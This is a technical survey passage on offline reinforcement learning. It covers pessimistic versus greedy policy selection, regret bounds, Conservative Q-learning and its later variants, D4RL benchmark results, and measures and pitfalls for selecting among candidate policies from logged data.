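Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, study how the guarantee depends on the records. They begin with a single repeated decision in which one action always brings a reward of 1/2, and every other action brings 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Suppose 910 of 1,000 records show the best action and 90 other actions appear once each. At least one of those 90 has almost certainly brought a reward of 1, so choosing the action with the highest recorded average picks one whose true average reward is 0.25.

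The margin for an action with n records is √(ln(2A/δ)/(2n)), where A is the number of actions. With δ = 0.001, the margin is 0.08 for the best action and 2.46 for an action seen once. Their lower bounds are 0.42 and at most −1.46, so the analyst picks the best action.

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that this failure of plain maximisation can occur at any sample size of at least 500. For each such size, there is a problem where the best action has at least a 91 per cent chance of appearing in each record, yet plain maximisation has an expected regret of nearly 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The problem may differ with the sample size, so collecting more records does not rule out the failure.

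They measure coverage by a constant C*, the largest ratio between how often the best policy would produce a situation and action and how often the records contain them. In a single repeated decision, C* is 1 divided by the share of records that show the best action, so it is 10 if one record in ten does. The best action then has about N/C* of the N records, so its margin is proportional to √(C*/N). By the argument above, the regret of the lower-bound rule is of the same order, apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving the regret bound takes about four times as many records, and keeping the same bound when C* is ten times larger takes about ten times as many.

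No rule can have a better worst case when C* is at least 2, again up to a logarithmic factor. When C* is below 2, the best action appears in more than half of the records on average, so the analyst can copy the most common action. This is the simplest form of imitation learning, and its regret falls exponentially with the number of records. If the best action has a two-thirds chance of appearing in each of 100 records, copying has a regret of at most about 0.003. Copying fails once C* exceeds 2, because the most common action may then be a bad one.

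An extremely wide margin turns the lower-bound rule into copying, and a zero margin turns it into plain maximisation. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of their margin gives the best possible rate both above and below C* = 2. The conflict disappears when there are at least two kinds of situation. With S kinds, the regret of the lower-bound rule is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

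$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,(C^*-1)}{N}}+\frac{S}{N},$$

and no rule has a better worst case at any value of C*. With ten kinds of situation and 10,000 records, the formula gives 0.001 for records made entirely by experts (C* = 1) and 0.033 for C* = 2. The analyst does not need to know in advance how expert the recorded decisions were. The S/N term comes from situations so rare that the records may never show the best action in them.

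### Pessimism over a sequence of decisions

In a sequence of decisions, the optimizer's curse means that the learned policy tends to visit states and actions whose estimated values are too high by chance. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this form of the curse "spurious correlation" in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*

Their remedy, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last decision. At each step, the algorithm estimates the Bellman update, subtracts a penalty Γ(s,a) for uncertainty about action a in state s, and chooses the action with the highest result. It then uses the penalised values in the update for the preceding step. An action that leads towards rarely recorded states therefore loses value even if the action itself is common in the records.

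If the penalties are at least as large as the errors of the updates at every state, action and step, the regret satisfies

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where H is the number of steps and the average is over the states and actions that the best policy would reach. Errors elsewhere drop out for the same reason as before.

Suppose a clinic's best policy leads a patient through ten predictable combinations of condition and drug. If each combination is estimated separately, the penalty for one with n records is roughly proportional to 1/√n. When each combination has 400 records, the ten values of 1/√n add up to 0.5. If one combination has only 4 records, its value rises to 0.5 and the sum to 0.95, so a single combination with few records nearly doubles the bound. In this example, more records of other drugs for the same condition would not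 help.

Jin and colleagues point out that the learned policy can outperform the people who made the recorded decisions. If doctors mostly prescribed a poor drug and sometimes a good one, the records clearly show that the first drug is poor, and the bound depends on how often the doctors prescribed the good one.

The theorem assumes only that the penalty is valid and that the records come from the same process in which the policy will operate. The records need not cover the best policy, but if they don't, the bound may be too large to be informative. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that when C* is infinite, no method can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions.

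Jin and colleagues also prove a limit on all algorithms for linear problems, where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. For any algorithm, there is a problem and a way of collecting data that make the expected ratio of the algorithm's regret to the uncertainty along the best policy's path exceed a fixed constant. Pessimistic value iteration matches this limit up to factors that depend on the number of features and steps. Jin and colleagues conclude that no other policy could do better with the same data, but their proof concerns regret relative to uncertainty about the best policy.

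### Optimism has the same worst case

Xiao and colleagues challenge the claim that pessimism is the optimal choice. They study a single repeated decision with k actions, where action i has nᵢ records, and compare all rules that pick the action with the highest

$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where μ̂ᵢ is the average recorded reward. A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives plain maximisation and a positive α gives an optimistic rule. They prove that every α between −√(2 ln(k/δ)) and +√(2 ln(k/δ)), for a suitable small δ, has the same worst-case guarantee: regret of order 1/√n_min, up to a logarithmic factor, where n_min is the number of records of the least-tried action. No rule of any kind can improve on that order.

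This result is consistent with that of Rashidinejad and colleagues because the two papers define the worst case differently. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems in which the best action makes up at least a 1/C* share of the records. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of records for each action and allow any action to be the best, including one with very few records. A pessimistic rule is likely to miss the best action when that action has few records, just as an optimistic rule is likely to choose a bad action that has few records.

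The 20 candidates show both failures. In the second row of this table, one candidate is worth 1.5 instead of 0.9, and everything else stays the same:

| True values of the candidates | Average value from the highest estimate | Average value from the highest lower bound (3.5 standard errors) |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 worth 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| One worth 1.5, 19 worth 0.9 | 1.23 | 1.05 |

Plain maximisation finds the outstanding candidate about 56 per cent of the time and the lower-bound rule about 11 per cent. If these were the only two possibilities, plain maximisation would be better on average whenever the second was more than about 35 per cent likely.

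Xiao and colleagues also derive guarantees that depend on the problem. Pessimism does well if at least one good action has many records. Optimism does well if every action worse than some good one has many records, so that none of those worse actions can look better than it is. The guarantee for plain maximisation needs both conditions. In simulations with 100 actions, pessimism was best when most records were of the best or tenth-best action, and optimism was best when the top action or the top ten had few records.

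The condition for pessimism is usually easier to meet. If a random set of m out of k actions has unlimited records and the rest have one each, the pessimistic guarantee is better than the optimistic one with probability at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!. This bound is a half for two actions with one well recorded, and 99.6 per cent for ten actions with five well recorded. In simulations, the share of problems on which pessimism had the lowest regret also approached 1 as the number of actions grew. In real data, the well-recorded actions are not a random selection. If people choose actions competently, good actions are more likely to have many records, which favours pessimism further, but if people have systematically avoided the best action, the pattern of records counts against pessimism.

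Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule does nearly as well on every problem as the best rule for that problem. With two actions, a rule biased towards one of them does extremely well when that action is better. No single rule can match the better-suited biased rule in both cases, and where it falls short, the ratio of its regret to that rule's regret grows without limit as records accumulate. The practical loss may still be negligible, because both regrets shrink exponentially in the problems that the proof constructs.

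Xiao and colleagues justify pessimism by comparing a rule's regret with the difficulty of the problem. They measure difficulty by the expected error of a good estimate of the best action's value, made by an analyst who is told which action is best. They prove that the lower-bound rule's regret is at most about √(ln n) times this error, up to a constant factor, where n is the total number of records. For plain maximisation and optimism, the ratio of regret to error can exceed any such limit. Under this standard, a large regret is acceptable when the records contain little information about the best action. The result supports pessimism for a decision-maker who is willing to miss a good but poorly recorded option, but it gives no reason to accept that risk.

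### The Bayesian case for the highest average

A Bayesian analyst updates the prior with the logged data to obtain a posterior, a probability distribution over the possible true values. The natural criterion is then average regret over the problems the prior describes. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, proves that the best rule under this criterion is the greedy one, which picks the policy with the highest posterior mean without subtracting a penalty for uncertainty.

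The proof takes three steps. For any set of records D, the greedy policy π_G satisfies

$$E[V(\pi_G)\mid D]\;\ge\;E[V(\pi)\mid D]$$

for every policy π that an analyst might derive from D, because π_G maximises exactly this quantity. Averaging both sides over all possible records preserves the inequality. The average value of the truly best policy does not depend on which rule the analyst uses, so the rule with the highest average value also has the lowest average regret. This covers pessimistic rules as well as every other alternative. Aouali's simulations, which drew many problems from the assumed prior, also found a better average for the greedy rule than for a pessimistic one.

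The Bayesian result supports picking the highest *posterior mean*, which already includes the shrinkage that corrects the optimizer's curse. It does not justify picking the highest raw estimate, and is an argument only against deducting more after the correct shrinkage.

The greedy rule also needs informative records. Aouali's bound on average regret grows with the remaining uncertainty about the best action, much as the bound of Jin and colleagues does. For sequences of decisions, *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) proposes an algorithm that samples models from the posterior. This avoids the need to design a penalty, but the guarantee holds on average over the prior, not in the worst case.

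### Where the rules disagree

Greedy and pessimistic rules often choose the same action. *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024) notes that their choices are identical when the margin subtracted from the estimate is the same for every action. They differ only when the option with the higher estimate is also more uncertain. Suppose an existing policy has a posterior mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while a new one has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The greedy rule picks the new policy. A pessimistic rule that subtracts m standard deviations from each mean keeps the existing policy when 1.0 − 0.05m > 1.2 − 0.3m, which holds for any m above 0.8.

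If the prior is right and the errors are normal and independent, the new policy is worse than the existing one about 26 per cent of the time. Someone who makes many such decisions would still gain 0.2 per decision on average by switching, and a pessimist would miss that gain by keeping the existing policy.

A defender of pessimism can reply that the prior may be wrong, and that the error matters most for actions with the fewest records. If the prior treats actions separately, the posterior for an untried action is the same as the prior, and more records that lack that action will never correct it. An analyst who assumes that untried actions are good on average will keep choosing them. Aouali's proof assumes a correct prior and leaves open what can be guaranteed under a wrong one. A valid lower bound needs no prior over the values, but it does need a correct account of the estimation error.

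Defenders can also argue that an average over many problems is the wrong standard for a single decision that could do serious harm. Xiao and colleagues cite a 1989 result by Gilboa and Schmeidler that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, including aversion to uncertainty, should rank options by their worst expected outcome over a set of probability distributions. A Bayesian can answer that the measure of value should include serious harm. If it gives bad outcomes enough weight, the greedy rule will avoid a risky policy without a separate penalty. This answer works only if the analyst can put reasonable probabilities on the harm.

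Avoiding an inflated forecast is a weaker reason to choose pessimistically, because the organisation could pick the new policy for its higher posterior mean and still publish a lower bound as its forecast.

Even a decision-maker who cares only about the worst case need not choose by lower bound, because they could minimise the worst-case regret instead of maximising the worst-case value, a distinction Jiang and Xie make. Suppose one policy is certainly worth 0.5 and another could be worth anything from 0 to 1. Choosing by lower bound means taking the certain policy, whose regret is 0.5 if the other is worth 1. The uncertain policy has the same worst-case regret, which occurs if it is worth 0. Choosing between them by a coin toss reduces the worst-case expected regret to 0.25 but also lowers the worst-case expected value from 0.5 to 0.25.

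## Conservative Q-learning: the algorithm and its benchmark tests

Pessimistic value iteration works only if its penalties are at least as large as the errors of the updates. Those errors are hard to measure when a neural network estimates the Q-function, and by 2020 penalties based on measured uncertainty had mostly performed poorly. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) proposed a penalty that needs no estimate of uncertainty. It lowers the values of actions that the learned policy favours and raises the values of recorded actions. Researchers still use the algorithm, known as CQL, as a baseline.

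### A maximum at every step

Q-learning uses the Bellman update with a maximum. In the form that Levine and colleagues give, the target for Q(s,a) is

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

averaged over the possible next states s′. The optimizer's curse therefore operates in every update, and its errors accumulate.

Suppose every state offers ten equally good actions, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. At the last step, the highest of the ten estimates is too high by 1.54 on average. The update for the previous step uses this inflated number, so all ten of that step's estimates are 1.54 too high on average, and picking the highest adds another 1.54. After ten steps without discounting, the overestimate is 15.4. If the process never ends and γ = 0.99, the overestimate settles at 1.54/(1 − 0.99) = 154. For a policy fixed in advance, errors would also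 pass from later steps to earlier ones, but the positive and negative errors would cancel on average.

Actor-critic methods train a separate policy to choose actions with high Q-values instead of computing the maximum. This policy also favours overestimated actions, for the same reason.

Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, divide the error in the estimated value of each state and action into a part that arises at that step and a part passed back from the next step. A program that collects its own data can correct both parts, because it will try an overrated action, observe a poor outcome and lower the estimate. Logged data do not include that trial, and more records from the same behaviour policy would not supply it.

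With a neural network, the error can even grow without limit. Exact updates are guaranteed to shrink the largest error only if they cover every action. Suppose each recorded step brings a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, so the true value is 100. An alternative action is no better than the recorded one, but the network has no data on it and always predicts that it is worth 1.1 times as much. Each update uses the higher of the two predictions, so it multiplies the current estimate for the recorded action by 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089 and adds 1. Starting from zero, the estimate passes 100 after 27 updates and reaches about 57,000 after 100.

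### The objective

CQL adds two terms to the usual regression and chooses the Q-function that minimises

$$\alpha\Big(E_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-E_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,E_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-T(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here D is the logged data and T(s,a) is the Bellman target, computed from the previous Q-function. The behaviour policy, written μ in the importance-weighting formulas, is now β, and μ is now the distribution of actions that the algorithm penalises.

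The squared term is the ordinary regression on recorded actions. Minimising the objective also pushes down the average of Q over actions drawn from μ, which enters with a plus sign, and pushes up the average over recorded actions, which enters with a minus sign. The number α sets the strength of both pushes. All the averages run over recorded states, because the updates never evaluate Q at any other state.

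If μ is the policy being learned, the penalty falls on the actions this policy favours, which are the ones most likely to have positive errors. The main version of CQL instead recalculates μ as the Q-function changes, giving each action a probability proportional to e^Q(s,a). The two added terms then become α times

$$\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-E_{a\sim\beta}[Q(s,a)],$$

averaged over recorded states. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so the algorithm lowers the highest values in a state relative to the values of recorded actions. Kumar and colleagues needed only about 20 extra lines of code to add this to existing programs. They did not need a separate model of the behaviour policy, because the recorded actions are already samples from it.

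### The solution in a table

When the Q-function is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, the objective can be minimised one entry at a time. Apart from the frequency of the state, which multiplies everything equally, the part that contains Q(s,a) is

$$\alpha\,(\mu-\beta)\,Q+\tfrac12\,\beta\,(Q-T)^2 .$$

The derivative is zero when α(μ − β) + β(Q − T) = 0, which gives

$$Q(s,a)=T(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}-1\right).$$

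Each update therefore lowers the value of any action that μ takes more often than the behaviour policy does, and raises the others. With α = 0.1 and three actions, the changes are:

| Action | Behaviour probability | μ | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.70 | 0.2 | +0.07 |
| Occasional | 0.29 | 0.2 | +0.03 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 0.6 | −5.9 |

The rare action loses so much because μ takes it 60 times as often as the behaviour policy does. The three changes add up to zero when weighted by the behaviour probabilities.

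These figures hold μ fixed. In the version that recalculates μ, values of 1, 1 and 2.1 would produce the probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. As the rare action's value falls, its share of μ also falls, which weakens the penalty. With 1, 1 and 2.1 as targets, the solution is 1.04, 0.97 and 0.27. The rare action's value drops by 1.8 instead of 5.9, but the action still moves from first place to last.

For an action that nobody took, β is zero and the regression term disappears. Only αμQ remains, and it keeps falling as Q falls, so the table entry decreases without limit. Recalculating μ weakens the downward push as the value drops but never removes it. Kumar and colleagues assume in their proofs that every action appears in the data, and suggest clipping Q-values that leave a fixed range.

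A neural network behaves differently because the same weights produce the values of all actions. Lowering the value of an untried action also shifts the values of similar recorded actions. This worsens the regression fit, so the regression loss counteracts the decrease. How far an untried action's value falls depends on how much the action resembles recorded ones, on α and on how long training lasts.

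### What the proofs guarantee

Without the term that raises recorded actions, the tabular update is T − αμ/β. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability and a large enough α, this simpler method underestimates the true Q-value of every action in every recorded state. Full CQL lacks this guarantee because it can raise the estimate for a common action above its true value.

Full CQL instead gives a lower bound on the *policy's value* in each recorded state, meaning the average Q-value of the actions the policy would take. If μ is the policy π itself, each update changes this average by

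$$-\alpha\sum_a\pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}-1\right)=-\alpha\sum_a\frac{(\pi(a|s)-\beta(a|s))^2}{\beta(a|s)},$$

which is never positive. For a policy with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 in the example, the change is −3.5. The deductions also accumulate over time: if every state were like this one and γ were 0.99, the policy's value would end up about 352 too low.

The bound holds only if α is large enough to outweigh sampling error. α must be larger when the policy is closer to the behaviour policy, because the penalty shrinks towards zero. If the two policies are identical, the penalty is zero, and sampling error can leave the estimate too high whatever the value of α.

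Kumar and colleagues also prove the bound for a policy that changes slowly during training, and for Q-functions that are linear in known features, where it holds on average over recorded states. For neural networks, they prove a bound only under an approximation that treats the network as linear around its current weights. They left a rigorous analysis of deep networks to later work, so whether CQL underestimates values in practice has to be tested by experiment.

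A statistical margin shrinks as records accumulate, but the CQL penalty does not. If the records of a state grow from 1,000 to 100,000 and the rare action's share stays at 1 per cent, the action's statistical margin shrinks to a tenth. The penalty for the same α and μ stays at 5.9, because it depends on the ratio of probabilities, not the number of records. In theory an analyst could use a smaller α with more data, but the formula does not make that adjustment.

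Kumar and colleagues sketch a version whose penalty, α(μ − β)/n, does depend on counts. With α fixed, this penalty shrinks faster than sampling error as n grows, so they let α grow with n to keep the lower bound.

"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" also proves that, when Q-values are stored in a table, CQL is equivalent to maximising the return estimated from the data minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. The penalty applies even to actions whose value the data establish with certainty. The regret argument for lower bounds still holds, but the bound includes the best policy's penalty, which more data will not reduce unless α, the penalty's weight, also falls.

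### The experiments of 2020

Most of the original tests used D4RL, a public collection of logged data from simulated robots. Some datasets came from one policy, trained to either an expert or a "medium" level, and others mixed several policies. The score is roughly 0 for random behaviour and 100 for an expert. Kumar and colleagues compared CQL with behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions, and with earlier methods. The earlier methods included BEAR and BRAC, which keep the learned policy close to the recorded behaviour, and SAC, which was designed for learning with new trials.

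| Task and data | Copying | Best other earlier method | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, medium policy | 6.6 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| Two-legged walker, random and expert policies | 0.7 | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| One-legged hopper, medium and expert policies | 111.9 | 4.0 | 111.0 |
| Four-legged ant, medium maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| Four-legged ant, large maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| Robot hand with a pen, human demonstrations | 34.4 | 8.1 | 37.5 |
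| Robot hand with a pen, partly cloned data | 56.9 | 26.5 | 39.2 |

On data from a single policy, CQL was usually about as good as the best earlier method. Its largest advantages were on mixed data, where copying reproduces bad behaviour along with good, and on the mazes. No single recorded path through the harder mazes is a good solution, so a method has to join useful parts of different paths. Copying beat CQL on some data, including the partly cloned pen data.

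The same paper reports tests of CQL on five Atari games. With 1 per cent of the records from an earlier training run, CQL scored 14,012 on Q*bert, against 384 for the better of two methods without a conservative penalty. On Breakout, it scored 61 against 11. With 10 per cent of the records, CQL scored higher than the better of the other two methods on three games and lower on Seaquest and Asterix.

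The most direct test of overestimation compared the value each algorithm predicted for its own policy with that policy's actual return. The table shows the predicted value minus the actual return for the hopper. The ensemble methods use a common remedy for overestimation: they train several Q-functions separately and use the lowest prediction.

| Data | CQL | CQL without the raising term | Ensemble of 2 | Ensemble of 20 | BEAR |
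|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | −43 | −151 | +3.7 million | +24,050 | +66 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | +15 million | +2,470 | +1,399 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | +26 trillion | +885,000 | +4 |

CQL underestimated its policy's return in all three cases, and the raising term made the underestimate much smaller. The ensembles, which had no penalty on unrecorded actions, made far larger errors. On the medium and expert data, a good policy earned about 3,600 in total even without discounting, and the ensemble of 20 overestimated the return by more than six times that amount. The difference between the methods is too large for tuning to explain, although these results cover only three datasets for one simple robot.

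BEAR's overestimates were much smaller, but keeping a policy near the data does not necessarily correct the Q-function. On data from an expert hopper, BEAR's Q-function gave the best of several random actions a higher value than the recorded actions. The gap widened during training until the policy deteriorated. CQL ranked the recorded actions higher, and its policy did not deteriorate.

### Choosing α

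Kumar and colleagues tried both a fixed α of 5 and an automatic way of setting α on the robot tasks. For the automatic method, the analyst sets a limit τ on the gap between the smooth maximum and the average value of recorded actions. The program raises α when the gap is larger than τ and lowers it towards zero otherwise. The choice of method made a large difference in the mazes. In one medium maze, the success rate was 53 per cent with the automatic method and 21 per cent with the fixed α.

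The automatic method sets α but requires a choice of τ, which matters just as much. With a τ of 2, α sometimes rose into the millions and Q-values fell to around minus a million. On data from human demonstrations, a τ of 10 led to Q-values above a million in some cases, while a τ of 5 gave lower bounds. For Atari, Kumar and colleagues used an α of 4 with 1 per cent of the records and an α of 1 with 10 per cent, consistent with the theory that more data need less penalty.

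They chose τ by inspecting the predicted Q-values, without running any policy. This can reveal a setting that makes the values explode or collapse, but it is much less useful for choosing between two settings that both give plausible values but lead to different policies.

In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) later confirmed that CQL is sensitive to the choice of α. Its scores changed sharply when they varied α on several walker datasets. They cite three earlier papers that reported the same problem.

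### Too much pessimism

In *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yeom, Jo and colleagues (2024) isolated the unnecessary part of CQL's penalty in a simulated pendulum task. They fixed a policy and used CQL only to evaluate it. In one case, the recorded actions in the initial state were spread evenly between −2 and 2, while the policy's actions clustered around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The data covered the policy's actions, yet CQL greatly underestimated their values, and the underestimation grew with α.

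The tabular formula explains the result. The policy's probability density near 0 is about eight times that of the recorded actions, so CQL lowers the value there by about 7α. The average deduction over the policy's actions is 4.6α, or 46 when α is 10, and more data would not reduce it. In another case, the policy's actions fell in a gap between two clusters of recorded actions. Some penalty was necessary there, so setting α to zero everywhere would not have solved the problem.

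Suppose the clinic's doctors choose between drugs A and B by a coin toss, and unlimited records prove that A's recovery rate is 0.1 higher. A policy that gives A to a share p of patients is penalised for departing from the doctors' even split. With α = 0.1, its penalised value is highest at p = 0.5 + 0.1/(8 × 0.1) = 0.625, so more than a third of patients would still get the worse drug. The harm depends on how the program uses the Q-function. If it recalculates μ and then always takes the action with the highest Q-value, A keeps a lead of about 0.09 and every patient gets it.

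### Variants up to 2026

Yeom and colleagues' algorithm, EPQ, reduces the penalty in states where the behaviour policy often takes the actions that the learned policy favours. If the recorded probability of those actions is four times a chosen threshold, the penalty falls to a quarter. The threshold should be lower when there are more records, which brings the method closer to a statistical margin. In the pendulum task, EPQ greatly reduced the bias where the data covered the policy's actions and kept the penalty where they did not. Unlike CQL, EPQ needs an estimate of the behaviour policy.

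Shimizu, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning*, penalise only actions that lie further than a set distance from every action recorded in the same state. They reason that neural networks interpolate well between examples but extrapolate badly beyond them. For linear problems, they prove that for any setting of CQL, some setting of their method gives a value estimate that is at least as high and still a lower bound on the true value. The theory assumes that estimates for unpenalised actions are accurate to within a small error. This assumption fails if a small change in the action has a large effect, as in the treatment example where outcomes collapse near full strength. A new action close to the recorded ones then escapes the penalty even though its estimate may be inaccurate.

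Kim and Oh's method, CPQL, changes the Bellman target instead of the penalty. The usual target looks one recorded step ahead and then relies on the Q-function. CPQL combines targets that follow the recorded sequence for up to five steps, so it relies more on observed rewards. In theory, the resulting Q-function corresponds to a mixed policy that follows the behaviour policy with probability λ and the learned policy otherwise. This mixed policy stays closer to the data and needs less penalty. However, a large λ keeps the values close to those of the recorded behaviour, which is a disadvantage when that behaviour is poor.

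Zhang and colleagues return to measuring uncertainty. They train two Q-functions, take half the difference between their predictions as the uncertainty, and shift the policy's action to raise a lower bound on its value. With the setting they used, this bound is the lower of the two predictions, the same quantity that overestimated returns by millions in the 2020 tests. Their method uses the bound only to adjust the action within a small distance, and separately penalises departures from recorded behaviour.

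Kim and Oh's comparison on D4RL includes several of these methods. It also includes MCQ and CSVE, two milder descendants of CQL from 2022 and 2023, and IQL, which never evaluates unrecorded actions during training. Dividing their totals by the number of tasks gives these average scores:

| Method | Walking and running (15 tasks) | Robot hand (8 tasks) | Ant mazes (6 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 49.6 | 11.7 | 20.0 |
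| CQL | 67.3 | 11.7 | 50.6 |
| IQL | 68.9 | 14.8 | 63.0 |
| MCQ | 79.2 | 15.5 | 46.4 |
| CSVE | 74.8 | 21.1 | not reported |
| EPQ | 79.6 | 16.1 | 54.4 |
| CPQL | 83.5 | 20.8 | 66.3 |

Every later variant of CQL in the table scores higher than the original on walking and running tasks. Some of the largest gains are on datasets of random behaviour, where staying close to the data is least useful. On the random hopper dataset, CQL scored 7.9, MCQ 31.8 and CPQL 31.5. These results fit the view that CQL's penalty is often stronger than necessary, although the variants also differ from CQL in other ways.

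The size of the improvement is less certain, because scores for the same method vary between papers. For the walker with medium and expert data, copying scored 11.3 in the 2020 paper but 90.1 in Kim and Oh's runs, which removes most of CQL's original lead there. For the two-legged "half-cheetah" robot with random data, CQL scored 35.4 in 2020 but only 17.5 in the later comparison. CPQL's score of 38.8 is more than twice CQL's later score but only 3.4 points above its original one.

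## Controlled tests of choosing among candidate policies

In a controlled test, experimenters know each candidate policy's true value because they can run the policy in a simulator or because they generated the data themselves. They give a selection rule only the logged data and compare its choice with the true values. Such tests can show how rules perform on typical problems, while the proofs mostly concern the worst case.

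### Measures of a selection rule

Regret scores the choice itself, and expected disappointment scores the forecast that comes with it. A rule can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose three policies are worth 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70:

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Average error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | | |
| Evaluator A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 |
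| Evaluator B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

An evaluator that overstates every policy's value by the same amount makes poor forecasts but still finds the best policy, while a nearly exact evaluator can pick the wrong one. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which tested selection on a simulator of sepsis treatment, left out mean squared error on the grounds that scores only need to correlate with true values.

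Many tests report rank correlation, which is 1 when the estimated order is perfect and −1 when it is reversed. Mistakes anywhere in the list affect rank correlation, but regret depends only on which policy is ranked first. If an evaluator orders ten candidates correctly except that it moves the worst one to first place, the rank correlation is 0.45 and the organisation adopts the worst policy. If it puts the best policy first and reverses the other nine, the correlation is −0.45 and the regret is zero. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) also gives an example in which rank correlation is misleading.

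An organisation that can test the k highest-ranked policies cares about regret at k, the gap between the best of those k and the best candidate overall. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) divides this gap by the difference between the best and worst candidates, which makes results from different tasks easier to compare.

Regret can also be low because the test was easy. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulated benchmark for debt collection, the same candidate was best in all 190 runs of one study, so always choosing that candidate, without using the data, would have given zero regret.

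### Early tests of hyperparameter selection

Learning algorithms have hyperparameters, settings such as the size of a neural network or the α of conservative Q-learning, and each combination produces a different policy. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) notes that most papers on offline reinforcement learning avoid the problem of choosing among these policies by reporting results for the best settings. An analyst who has only logged data cannot run the policies to find the best settings.

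In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Paine, Paduraru and colleagues trained 256 policies for each of several simulated control tasks, then ran every policy for 100 episodes to measure its true value. Some policies copied the recorded actions, some copied them with a preference for actions that had high estimated values, and some came from D4PG, an algorithm that maximises the learned Q-function without staying close to the data. The Q-functions overestimated the values of nearly all the policies, especially those from D4PG. In extreme cases, such as the simulated humanoid tasks, D4PG appeared to produce the best policy but produced the worst.

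Paine and colleagues then held each policy fixed and trained a new Q-function for it on the same data, a method called fitted Q-evaluation. This greatly reduced the overestimation, probably because a new Q-function doesn't repeat every error that the policy had learned to exploit. For the two methods that stay close to recorded behaviour, the rank correlation was above 0.9 on most tasks, and regret at five was often close to zero. For D4PG on the humanoid tasks, the ranking was still poor. The evaluator was therefore least reliable for the policies furthest from the data, which are also the ones an organisation would consider when looking for a new strategy.

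### When importance weighting favours the worse policy

Importance weighting is unbiased, but using it to choose between two policies can still mean picking the worse one more often than the better one. To see why, suppose two policies are each run directly, once. One always earns 0.3, and the other earns 1 with a probability of 40 per cent and nothing otherwise. The second policy is better on average, but it earns less than the first 60 per cent of the time.

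In *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill call such a selection rule unfair and show that multiplying weights makes the problem much worse. In one example, an agent moves along a chain of ten states. A step right earns 10 in the last state and nothing elsewhere. A step left earns 1 and returns the agent to the start. Over 200 steps, a policy that goes right 99 per cent of the time earns about 1,730, while one that goes left 99 per cent of the time earns about 198.

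The behaviour policy chooses each action by a coin toss, so both candidate policies are equally far from it. With 1,000 recorded sequences, importance weighting still rated the short-sighted policy higher about 60 per cent of the time. When Doroudi and colleagues rescaled the weights by their average, the figure rose to about 95 per cent. The records contain few long runs to the right, so they rarely include the rewards that make the other policy better.

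In the second example, a sequence lasts either 2 steps or 80, with equal probability. One policy earns its rewards mainly in short sequences and the other mainly in long ones. Running the policies directly gave values of 1.39 and 39.52, but the median importance-weighted estimates were 0.98 and 0.01. The logged actions were chosen by coin toss, so they almost never match a policy's choices for 80 steps in a row, and the estimates miss nearly all the reward from long sequences. Choosing by a lower bound on each policy's value would not help, because the better policy's estimate is usually already far too low.

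### Lower bounds from betting

An ordinary standard error is also unreliable when weights are large, because the records may contain none of the rare outcomes that count most. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound for single decisions that holds for weights of any size, as long as outcomes are never negative.

To test whether a policy could be worth as little as ν, imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets a fraction b of it on each record. If Y is the record's reweighted outcome, the bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by

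$$1-b+b\,\frac{Y}{\nu}.$$

With ν = 0.5 and b = 0.05, an outcome of 0 multiplies wealth by 0.95, an outcome of 2 by 1.15 and an outcome of 10 by 1.95. If ν is the policy's true value, Y/ν averages 1, so the bets are fair and the gambler's wealth has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. For δ = 0.05, the analyst rejects any guess ν that would have turned a starting wealth of 1 into more than 20. The lower bound is the smallest guess that remains.

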